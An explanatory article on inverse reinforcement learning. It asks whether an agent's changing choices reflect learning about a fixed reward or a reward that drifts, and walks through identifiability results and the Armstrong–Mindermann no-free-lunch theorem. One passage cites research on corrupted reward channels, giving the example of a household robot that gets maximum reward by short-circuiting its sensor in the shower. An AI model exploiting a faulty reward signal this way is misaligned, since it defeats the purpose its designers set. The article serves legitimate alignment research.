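# Changing choices: learning under a fixed reward or a reward that drifts?

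## What is the difference between learning and a change of reward?

Inferring what an agent wants from what it does is a standard problem in economics and machine learning. Most methods assume that the agent's way of choosing stays the same while it is observed, but it often changes. For example, a listener on a streaming service might play jazz every evening for some weeks and then switch to folk. She may have been playing jazz as part of a search for what she enjoys, and would have enjoyed folk more all along. Or jazz may have been what she wanted at the time, and her taste then changed.

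### Reward, policy and belief

A reward function, written $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The number represents how much the agent wants that action in that situation. For the listener, the situation is an evening at home and the actions are the records she could put on. When an action has later consequences, a sensible agent also counts the rewards it leads to. The total is called the value of the action and is usually written $Q(s,a)$. If her choice one evening doesn't affect later evenings, value and reward are equal.

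A policy gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and it may also depend on the agent's whole history. A belief is the probability $P(w)$ an agent gives to $w$, one way the world might be. A Bayesian agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, $P(w \mid \text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid w)\,P(w)$. An agent that is unsure of its own rewards can still act on the reward it expects given the signals so far, $\hat R_t(a) = E[R(a) \mid \text{signals up to } t]$.

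Real agents do not always take the best action. A common way to allow for this is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the agent picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how closely choice follows reward. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always taking the best action. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the agent chooses the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 3$.

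Regret is the reward an agent loses by comparison with the best available policy. If the same decision comes round $T$ times, then

$$\text{Regret}_T = T \max_a R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t).$$

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round goes to zero over time. It may still make many mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. For example, if an agent loses one unit of reward in each of its first ten rounds and nothing afterwards, its total regret stays at 10, but its average regret falls to 0.01 per round by round 1,000.

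Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. In its Bayesian form, the observer computes $P(R \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid R)\,P(R)$, which favours reward functions that make the observed choices likely. The best policy for a human expert may not be the best for a machine with a different body or different abilities (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), so an inferred reward function is more likely to carry over than copied behaviour. The method also works on large datasets. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

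To work out how likely some choices are under a given reward, the observer needs a model of how the agent chooses actions based on what it wants. This model is called a planner. It maps a reward function to a policy and includes all of the agent's rationality, errors and biases. One planner returns the best policy, another the Boltzmann-rational one, and a third a policy that puts too little weight on the future. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a decomposition of it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) notes that, in practice, the researcher assumes a type of planner before the inference begins. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem concerns the case where the researcher makes no such assumption.

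### The two accounts

On the learning account, the agent's reward function stays fixed while its beliefs or skill change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) formalises this in two ways. The first is a no-regret learner. The second is an agent that chooses Boltzmann-rationally using its current estimate $\hat R_t$ of the true reward $R$. The estimate's total error over $T$ steps must grow more slowly than $T$, so its average error goes to zero. The paper gives the everyday example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are their favourite.

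On the drift account, the agent's reward changes over time, giving a sequence $R_1, R_2, \dots$, and its policy at time $t$ is a good one for $R_t$. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model such changes in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their reward function depends on a person's state of mind $\theta$, and an AI system's actions can alter both $\theta$ and the outside situation. The person may therefore assign different rewards to the same event before and after $\theta$ changes. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and help her order fast food.

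*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) puts both accounts into one notation, in which $u_t$ is a person's utility (the economist's word for reward) at time $t$. In the general model, $u_t$ can follow any random process. In the special case of learning, the person has a fixed but unknown taste $\tilde u$, and $u_t = E[\tilde u \mid \text{information at } t]$. In the basic model, past choices do not affect present utility, which rules out both habit and a listener who learns only about the records she plays. The paper also discusses how to extend the model to such cases.

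Learning and a change of reward also differ in regret. A learner usually has some regret from its early rounds, measured against one fixed reward. An agent whose reward drifts, but who always takes the best action, has no regret measured against the reward it had at the time.

Learning and a change of reward can happen to the same person at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* separates epistemic change, in which someone comes to know what an experience is like, from personal change, in which their core preferences or life goals shift. A first taste of Vegemite probably brings only epistemic change, while falling in love tends to bring both. A change that follows new information isn't necessarily learning about a fixed reward. A listener who hears that an old friend has died may lose her liking for the band they used to see together. The news caused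 the change, but it was not evidence about how much she would enjoy the music with her old taste.

### Three things an agent can learn

An agent can learn facts about the world, how to act well, or what it likes.

If the listener discovers that the service has far more good folk music than she had supposed, she has learned something about where to find what she wants, but she still wants the same things from a record. Sometimes an observer knows enough about the reward to isolate beliefs of this sort. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game. The researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, placed some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, and inferred what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction.

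Skill is different. A beginner at chess may know every rule, want to win, and lose all the same. An observer who takes good play for granted will conclude that the beginner is trying to lose, an error that Carroll and colleagues cite as a known hazard of inferring rewards. Skill and knowledge of facts can be hard to pull apart, however. The simulated learners of Giles and Chan keep a table of estimated values, all zero at the start, and after each visit to a situation they average in the latest result:

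$$\hat Q \leftarrow \frac{N}{N+1}\,\hat Q + \frac{1}{N+1}\,y,$$

where $N$ counts the visits and $y$ is the newest estimate of what the action brings. An agent like this gets better at its task without holding any separate belief about how its surroundings work.

Learning what one likes is the kind of learning closest to drift, because the person is learning about the reward itself. Giles and Chan mention people who cannot know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. In another of their examples, someone hired to label images misreads the instructions and later gets them right. That person has learned a fact about what the employer meant, though an observer might think the labeller's goal had changed.

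It is also unclear what counts as a change of reward under the drift account. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another. We can call that a change of reward, or we can treat "has just eaten" as part of the situation $s$ and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues think that fullness, moods and new beliefs should generally not count as changes of reward. But they acknowledge that present methods for learning rewards do not separate such factors from preferences, so their $\theta$ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The drift account in the strict sense covers only changes in the reward function, not changes in beliefs.

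### What the observer sees

In the set-up of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the learner chooses each action knowing every earlier situation, every earlier action and the reward each action brought. The observer sees the same situations and actions but not the rewards. A streaming service is in much the same position. Its log shows which record the listener chose and when, but not what she believed about folk beforehand, what she heard at a friend's house, or how much she enjoyed any of it. The service could ask about her tastes, but her answer would be more behaviour, and interpreting it would require an assumption about how she puts her feelings into words.

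Choices therefore reflect several hidden causes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and a bias towards the present together from the paths that agents take through a simple grid. The inference depends on a model, chosen in advance, of how these causes combine to produce an action.

The number of agents the observer can watch also matters. Over twenty evenings with two genres to choose from, one listener could produce any of 1,048,576 sequences, and the observer sees only one of them. With a large population of similar listeners, the observer has choice frequencies, such as the share who played jazz first and, among those, the share who played folk next. Frick and colleagues take frequencies of this kind as their data. They write $\rho_t(a \mid h)$ for the probability of choosing $a$ at time $t$ after history $h$, and interpret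 it as the behaviour of a large population.

The history $h$ is essential. Suppose that 60% of listeners play jazz in the first week and 60% in the second. The same people may be playing jazz both weeks, or everyone may be deciding afresh each week with a 60% chance of choosing jazz. We can distinguish these cases by following the people who played jazz in the first week, since all of them play it again if the listeners stay the same, but only 60% do if everyone decides afresh.

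Frick and colleagues found that choice frequencies over time distinguish a person learning about a fixed taste from one whose utility evolves arbitrarily, which a single round of choices cannot do. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) reaches the same conclusion when beliefs about the world vary as well as tastes. Both results require these frequencies, but a long log from one listener would provide them only if she were in the same condition every evening, and whether she is remains in dispute.

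### Equivalent explanations

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they give the same probability to everything the observer can see, so more data of the same kind will never favour one over the other. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. The same data can therefore identify a reward under some assumptions but not under others.

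The Boltzmann formula can be explained in two ways. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent always takes the best action, but its choices look random to an observer because its reward includes passing influences that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, the agent prefers varied choices for their own sake. If the hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the two versions give exactly the same choice probabilities.

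Some equivalences are harmless, and the plainest is a change of scale. Take a reward function $R$ and form $R' = cR + d$, with $c$ positive. For an agent facing the same choice each evening, the best action under $R$ is also the best under $R'$. The two differ as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. A Boltzmann-rational agent behaves in the same way, provided $\beta$ is adjusted: the added constant $d$ cancels out of the formula, and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ undoes the multiplication. What choice probabilities do reveal is differences in value, since

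$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)].$$

Researchers deal with the remaining freedom in the rewards by convention. For instance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues require the rewards of all actions to add up to a fixed total.

When rewards may change over time, this freedom applies at each moment separately (own derivation). If an agent always takes the best action and all its rewards double, its choices stay the same, so calling the doubling a drift explains nothing about them. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Its choices become more consistent, and an observer cannot tell whether the agent now wants the same things more strongly or chooses more carefully.

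Other equivalences do matter. When actions have later consequences, one can add to the reward a bonus for reaching certain situations and a matching penalty for leaving them. Rawat and Rust explain that this leaves behaviour unchanged in the original environment, but that the old and new rewards lead to different behaviour once the effects of actions change. In general, behaviour provides too few numbers to determine all the unknowns. By their count, a problem with ten situations and two actions has 211 unknowns covering rewards, beliefs and patience, and the policy provides 10 numbers. Better data can help with part of this. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity in the reward, at least under the standard assumption that the expert chooses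 in a Boltzmann-like way.

Whether the listener was learning or her taste drifted determines whether a friend who pressed folk on her in the first week would have helped her. The friend would have spared her some weeks of music she enjoyed less if she was learning, but would have made those weeks less enjoyable if her taste drifted, because she still preferred the music she was already playing.

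## Why can the same changing choices be explained both ways?

For any finite record of one agent's choices, an observer can construct a drifting reward that makes every choice the best one. The observer can often do the same with a fixed reward that the agent learns about through a series of private signals. The second explanation needs more assumptions, most importantly that the agent's information is hidden from the observer.

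### A drifting reward for any choices

Suppose an agent follows the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and each of them names one action for every situation. At time $t$, give the agent the reward function

$$R_t(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi_t(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi_t$ receives a reward of 1, and no action gives more than 1, so $\pi_t$ is optimal for $R_t$. This is still true when actions have later consequences. If the agent plans as though $R_t$ will last, it expects to receive 1 at every future step by continuing to follow $\pi_t$. If it foresees the changes, it receives 1 at every step by following each policy in turn. In both cases, no other plan can give a higher total.

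The construction works for any record. With two genres over twenty evenings, the listener could play 1,048,576 different sequences, and the construction supplies a sequence of tastes for each. The exact rewards matter little, since 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same choices as 1 and 0. But the chosen action has to be strictly better than the others. An agent that is indifferent between its options might choose any of them, so an equal, constant reward for every option would fit every record without drift. *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) excludes such explanations by requiring every choice to be strictly optimal.

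The same reward function can describe an agent known to be learning. In one proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the observer assumes at each step that the learner's reward is 1 for its most recent action and 0 for every other action. The observer's estimate therefore changes whenever the learner switches actions, although the true reward in their model never changes.

Because this reward is a copy of the policy, it fits the listener's past choices perfectly but does not predict her next one. An observer could have given the same explanation whatever she played, so her choices are not evidence that the reward drifted.

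### A fixed reward and private signals

On the learning account, the listener's reward is fixed, but she does not know it. Suppose one genre would give her a reward of 1 and the other 0, and let $p_t$ be her probability at time $t$ that jazz is the better one. She expects a reward of $p_t$ from jazz and $1 - p_t$ from folk, so she plays jazz whenever $p_t$ is above 0.5.

Suppose also that she gets information from reviews or music in cafés, regardless of what she plays. If she could learn about folk only by playing it, she might try it while still expecting jazz to be better. Deb and Renou point out that when choices affect neither the information nor the state of the world, choosing the best option on current beliefs is also the best long-run plan.

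Now take any sequence of beliefs $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof of Deb and Renou's main theorem contains a recipe for signals that lead a Bayesian agent along it. At each step there are two possible signals, and the one that the agent receives satisfies

$$\frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{jazz better})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{folk better})} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \cdot \frac{1-p_{t-1}}{p_{t-1}}.$$

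Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by this ratio, taking them from $p_{t-1}/(1-p_{t-1})$ to $p_t/(1-p_t)$. Many pairs of probabilities between 0 and 1 have the required ratio, so each signal has a positive chance of arriving, and so does the whole series. To explain a given record, the observer picks a belief above 0.5 for every jazz evening and below 0.5 for every folk evening. The beliefs must be strictly between 0 and 1 because no signal can change the belief of a Bayesian who is already certain.

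A similar argument covers many situations and actions with later consequences (own derivation). Let the unknown reward be 1 for doing what some policy $w$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. At time $t$ the agent gives probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ to $w = \pi_t$. A rare signal makes the agent nearly certain of the next policy, and without that signal it stays nearly certain of the policy it already favoured. Departing from $\pi_t$ lowers the agent's expected reward now by at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. It can gain at most $\varepsilon$ at each later step, because the favoured policy already gives an expected reward of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and the maximum is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/(T+2)$, departing never increases the agent's expected total reward.

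### The listener and her twin

The listener begins by giving probability 0.6 to jazz being better for her. She then receives a signal in favour of folk, of a type that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule her belief in jazz becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.44} \approx 0.27.$$

If the listener always plays the genre she thinks is better, she switches from jazz to folk. A twin who knows exactly what she likes, and learns nothing, makes the same switch if her rewards for jazz and folk are 0.6 and 0.4 on the first evening and 0.27 and 0.73 on the second. If the listener gets a signal of the same quality in favor of jazz before the third evening, her belief that jazz is better returns to 0.6, and the twin's reward for jazz can return to 0.6 too.

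The match holds for noisy choices too. The table gives the chance that each of them plays jazz if both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 5$ (own derivation).

| Evening | Listener's latest signal | Her belief that jazz is better | Twin's rewards (jazz, folk) | Chance of jazz, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | for folk | 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 3 | for jazz | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.73 |

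How likely a learner is to keep changing her mind depends on her signals, which the observer does not know. With signals of this quality, a listener who always plays the genre she thinks better has only about 3 chances in 100 million of alternating between jazz and folk for twenty evenings. Other signals make alternation likely (own derivation). Suppose she gives jazz a 0.501 probability of being better. With probability 99.6% she receives a faint hint that lowers this to 0.499, and otherwise she becomes certain of jazz. From 0.499, a faint hint in the other direction raises it to 0.501 with the same probability, and otherwise she becomes certain of folk. These probabilities are consistent with Bayes' rule, and they give her about a 93% chance of alternating for all twenty evenings. She gains almost nothing from each switch, but each is the right choice given her beliefs at the time. The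 observer therefore has to assume something about how strong her signals are, or how much she cares about such small gains, before calling frequent switching improbable for a learner.

### Relabelling a Boltzmann learner

The twin's match with the listener is one case of a general equivalence (own derivation). In the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a Boltzmann-rational learner with true reward $R$ and current estimate $\hat R_t$ chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$. A second Boltzmann-rational agent, with the same $\beta$ but a true reward of $R_t = \hat R_t$ at time $t$, chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R_t(a)}$, which is the same expression. Their choice probabilities match at every step, so every sequence of choices has the same probability for both agents.

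The learner's choice probabilities depend on the true reward $R$ only through the learner's estimate of it, and the process that forms this estimate is part of the learner's planner.

If the learner's estimate depends on private signals, the second agent's reward has to vary at random in the same way. Suppose a large group of listeners all start at 0.6 and receive signals as often as they expect. About 44% receive the signal for folk and move to 0.27, while the other 56% receive the signal for jazz and move to 0.86. On the second evening, about 59% of the group play jazz. A group of twins produces the same 59% if 44% move to rewards of 0.27 and 0.73, and 56% to rewards of 0.86 and 0.14. The twins also match the listeners' joint frequencies for both evenings, so the observer could not tell the groups apart by following individuals.

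When actions have later consequences, the learner chooses by an estimated value $\hat Q_t(s,a)$. The drifting agent then needs a reward that produces those values, and subtracting what the next situation $s'$ is worth gives one:

$$R_t(s,a) = \hat Q_t(s,a) - E\left[\max_{a'} \hat Q_t(s',a')\right].$$

An agent that plans as though this reward will last assigns each action the value $\hat Q_t(s,a)$, so it chooses as the learner does.

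Choices made under a drifting reward can also be explained as learning under a fixed one, but only on a condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning. Their model describes learning only because it requires the estimate's average error to go to zero. A drifting reward meets this requirement if it settles quickly enough. A reward that alternates forever between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) does not, because its average error relative to any fixed reward is at least 0.1 per step. Over any finite stretch, however, the total error is finite, so an observer who does not know the rate of learning cannot rule out a learner who has not yet settled.

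### What counts as improving

Whether a learner can explain any sequence of choices depends on what "getting better" requires.

On the strictest reading of the learning account, every switch must be to an option with a higher fixed reward. A single return to an abandoned option then refutes the account (own derivation). If the listener moves from jazz to folk and later goes back, each genre would need a higher reward than the other, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises if she tries other genres before returning to jazz. With two genres and twenty evenings, she can switch at most once, so only 40 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences fit this reading.

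When the listener chooses in several situations, even a record without repeated policies can fail this test. Suppose she chooses one genre for mornings and another for evenings, and what she plays at one time does not affect her enjoyment at the other. She goes from jazz at both times to folk at both times, then to jazz in the morning and folk in the evening, and finally to folk in the morning and jazz in the evening. If every change were a gain, both mixed policies would have to be worth more than both unmixed ones. This is impossible because each pair of policies includes each genre once in the morning and once in the evening, so the two pairs have the same total reward.

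Few real learners would pass such a test. People try things that turn out worse, and good evidence sometimes misleads. A Bayesian learner's switches only have to be improvements according to her beliefs at the time. If the observer sees neither her prior nor her signals, the construction above shows that no finite sequence of her choices between jazz and folk can refute the account. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about laboratory experiments, that unless the analyst restricts how subjects understand the experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or stubborn attachment to old beliefs.

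An observer who knows the agent's payoffs can rule out more. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) studies this case, with the agent's prior and signals still hidden. In one example, a chief executive can invest 1 unit in a project and later a second unit. The project returns 4 units if both investments are made and conditions are good, and nothing otherwise. Investing once and then pulling out always loses 1 unit, which is worse than never investing. A rational executive could still do this after hearing good news before the first decision and bad news before the second.

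In the other main example, a firm bets on one of two technologies, either now or later. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one 3, and waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor $\delta$ below 1. If the firm picks by coin toss now, it gets 4 on average whichever technology is better, while waiting gets it at most $5\delta$. So if $\delta$ is below 0.8, no information could have made waiting the best choice.

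De Oliveira and Lamba prove that only this type of argument can rule out a sequence of choices. A Bayesian agent could never have chosen a given sequence if and only if a single rule for deviating beats it. The rule can depend only on the agent's choices so far. It must yield a higher payoff than the given sequence in every state of the world, and never a lower one than any other sequence it would replace. No such rule exists for the executive, because a rule of staying out would also cost her the profit from investing twice when conditions are good. No such rule can exist for the listener either, because each genre is the better one in some state and switching carries no penalty.

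We can infer little from these results about whether the agent uses Bayes' rule. De Oliveira and Lamba note that an agent that updates incorrectly could produce the same sequences, as long as it treats the same states as impossible.

Their theorem assumes that information does not depend on the agent's actions. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends it to information that does. How the listener gets her information can matter a great deal (own derivation). Suppose she learns exactly how much she will always enjoy a genre from one evening with it, and has no other way to learn. If she is never indifferent, only six of the 1,048,576 sequences fit. For each starting genre, she can stay with it throughout, or try the other on the second evening and then settle on whichever she liked more. She has no reason to try the other genre later, because she would learn nothing by waiting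 and have fewer evenings left to benefit. If her enjoyment varies without limit from night to night, every sequence is possible again, because a bad enough evening can always make her leave a genre and a good enough one can always make her stay.

The weakest reading requires only that the agent have no regret in the long run. No finite record can violate this, since the agent could play perfectly from the next evening onwards and its average regret would still go to zero. If the reward may be the same for every choice, even an infinite record cannot violate it, because every sequence has zero regret when jazz and folk are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar case in a proof, in which a learner always takes the same action. The learner has no regret under a reward that favours that action, and none under a reward that treats all actions alike, so an observer cannot tell which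 reward it has.

The no-regret account is testable only if the observer assumes a size for the reward gap and a rate of learning, since neither can be read from the listener's log alone (own derivation). Suppose the better genre is worth 1 more than the other each evening, and total regret after $T$ evenings never exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. In 100 evenings the listener can then choose the worse genre at most 10 times. If she plays each genre 50 times, she has chosen the worse one 50 times, whichever it is, and the account fails.

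### What common learning can explain

Deb and Renou make fewer assumptions about preferences than de Oliveira and Lamba. Their observer sees several people choose repeatedly between $x$ and $y$ but doesn't know their preferences, prior or signals. Action $x$ is right in one state of the world and $y$ in the other. The people start with the same prior and receive the same signals, so at any time $t$ they share a belief $p_t$ that $x$ is the right action. They may differ in how much they mind each type of error, so person $i$ chooses $x$ when $p_t$ is above a fixed personal threshold $u_i$.

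The model can explain a set of choices if and only if the set contains no cycle. A cycle occurs when two people choose differently at one time and have swapped choices at another. Suppose Ann chooses $x$ and Bob chooses $y$ in March, and they swap in June. Ann's switch would require the shared belief to fall, while Bob's would require it to rise. If there are no cycles, one can rank people by how readily they choose $x$, give them thresholds in that order, and pick a belief for each period that separates those who chose $x$ from those who chose $y$. The earlier recipe for signals then produces these beliefs.

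Shared learning with fixed preferences can explain any finite sequence of choices from one person, because a cycle requires two people. The proof keeps the state of the world fixed, so the observer cannot tell whether the agents are learning about a stable world or following a changing one. Deb and Renou add that the shared beliefs might change only because the world does, without any learning. They conclude that Bayesian updating is not testable in this setting. The listener's log therefore also fits an explanation in which her taste is fixed and she does not need to learn about it, but the quality of the new folk releases goes up and down.

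Deb and Renou illustrate the use of a second agent with an example in which two employers receive the same six applications in the same order. Employer 1 invites the second man to an interview and rejects the second woman, while Employer 2 rejects that man and invites that woman. These decisions form a cycle, so shared beliefs and fixed standards cannot explain all of them. But there is no cycle within the decisions about men or within those about women. The data therefore fit employers who share their beliefs but apply different standards to men and women. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination.

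The conclusion depends on the employers having the same information. If each may receive private signals of any kind, learning can explain every set of choices, even when all the agents have identical preferences. Deb and Renou consider an intermediate case, in which people always agree on the direction of the news but disagree about its strength. If the state of the world is fixed, a cycle between two consecutive periods still refutes the model. If the state can change, no set of choices can refute it. An observer who finds a cycle can thus still assume that preferences are fixed by dropping the assumption of shared information.

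### Drift can copy every learner

For any learner with a fixed reward, an observer can define an agent whose reward drifts but who makes the same choices. At each moment, the agent's reward for an action equals the value the learner puts on that action. If the learner explores, this value must include what the learner expects to gain from new information. This construction works for one person or many, and for shared or private signals.

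Whether a learner can copy every drifting agent depends on the data. A learner can do so when there is one finite log and private signals are unrestricted, as in the jazz and folk example. Learning cannot always reproduce the choices of two drifting people who are known to share their information, because their tastes may drift in opposite directions and form a cycle. Choice frequencies from a large population restrict learners further. Frick and colleagues show that even an arbitrary random process of utilities must satisfy some conditions linking one period to the next. Learners must satisfy additional conditions.

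The restrictions on learners also depend on whether their expectations have to be correct. Suppose every listener in a large group moves from a belief of 0.6 in jazz to 0.27, although each has her own taste and gets her own signals. If they had known this was coming, they would have started at 0.27. But each may have expected the signal for folk with a probability of only 44%, and then they all received it. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, assumes that the observer sees the beliefs themselves and proves that, with finitely many states, Bayes' rule then forbids only coming to believe in something one had ruled out. A later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), gives a sufficient condition that is easy to check, namely that the prior is a mixture of the average later belief and some other belief. The listeners satisfy it, since 0.6 is 44% of the way from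 0.86, the belief that a signal for jazz would have produced, to 0.27. So they can all be Bayesian learners with fixed tastes who were wrong about how often each signal would come.

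## How does this extend the no-free-lunch result about values and rationality?

The equivalence between learning and drift follows from a broader result about inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the observer assumes nothing about how well the agent pursues its reward. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after earlier theorems showing that no optimisation method is best across all possible problems.

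Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had stated the problem informally in 2015. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how the observer could find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open even with all that data, because people make mistakes. A machine can imitate a person if it has an accurate model of their behaviour, but to do better than the person it also has to know which of their actions were mistakes. It can predict the actions accurately without knowing that. Christiano thought that a simple model of mistakes works in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but that a general one would be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

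### Any reward fits any policy

In the model of Armstrong and Mindermann, a policy $\pi$ names one action for each situation, and rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are a decomposition of $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows how the environment works and the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, but does not know $p$ or $R$.

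Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The planner that turns every reward function into $\pi$ proves this. The second is that any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function, which is true by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never produce the behaviour. For example, one change of genre rules out a planner that always repeats its first choice.

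The same point holds for an observer who reasons with probabilities. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

so the observer cannot calculate it without a prior probability $P(p)$ for each planner. Suppose the observer does have a prior over pairs. Each pair that is compatible with $\pi$ predicts it with certainty, so watching the agent eliminates the incompatible pairs and leaves the odds between the others as they were.

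The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them, and a physicist can ignore the difference. But the difference between two sets of preferences can matter a great deal, because an AI may act very differently depending on which set it tries to satisfy.

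Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be. To infer a reward function from behaviour, the observer needs a normative assumption, such as that people usually choose what they like. They infer that people must share some such assumptions, because people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

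### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann call absurd decompositions degenerate and give three that exist for every policy. Suppose the listener plays jazz on weekdays and folk at weekends.

In the indifferent pair, $(p_\pi, 0)$, the reward is zero for everything and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Under this pair, the listener wants nothing and plays her records only out of routine.

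The greedy pair is $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The reward function $R_\pi$ is the copy of the policy that earlier supplied a drifting taste. It gives 1 to the action $\pi$ prescribes and 0 to any other, and the planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this reading, the listener is perfectly rational and wants exactly the records she chooses. A similar pair works for noisy behaviour, since a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ and reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ chooses each action with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ (own derivation).

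The anti-greedy pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The listener gets a reward of $-1$ for each record she plays and would get 0 for any other, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

The observer can't use regret to choose among these pairs, because regret depends on the reward function. The listener has no regret under the indifferent or greedy pair, but she loses a full unit every evening under the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that all three pairs are among the simplest explanations of any policy, so a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them either.

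### Acting without knowing the reward

An observer who cannot find the right reward function can try to act acceptably under all of them, but there is a limit to how well this can work. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered robots whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that receives the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. They proved that if there is no restriction on how the signal can be wrong, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an observer of human behaviour, treating a person's actual policy as a corrupted version of the best one.

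The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the mirror of $R$ be $1 - R$. Over $t$ steps, a policy that collects a total of $G$ under $R$ collects $t - G$ under the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get under $R$. The best total under the mirror is then $t - m$, so the policy's two regrets are

$$M - G \quad \text{and} \quad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m.$$

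They add up to $M - m$ for any policy, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the reward function with the largest $M - m$ gives the bound.

For example, suppose an assistant chooses between jazz and folk for the listener on each of ten evenings, and she gets 1 when it plays the genre she prefers and 0 otherwise. Playing only jazz gives a regret of 10 if she prefers folk. Playing each genre five times gives a regret of 5 whichever she prefers, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret. The assistant could have chosen this plan without watching her at all.

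The bound compares a reward function with its opposite. It does not measure the loss from mistaking learning for drift, since the rewards under those two explanations may lead to the same choice in most cases.

### Why more environments do not help

Researchers already knew that behaviour does not determine a reward function, but the ambiguities they had studied were less serious. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds. Representational ambiguity includes the scale of the rewards, which is harmless, and the constant reward function, which fits any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises when two really different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer happened to watch.

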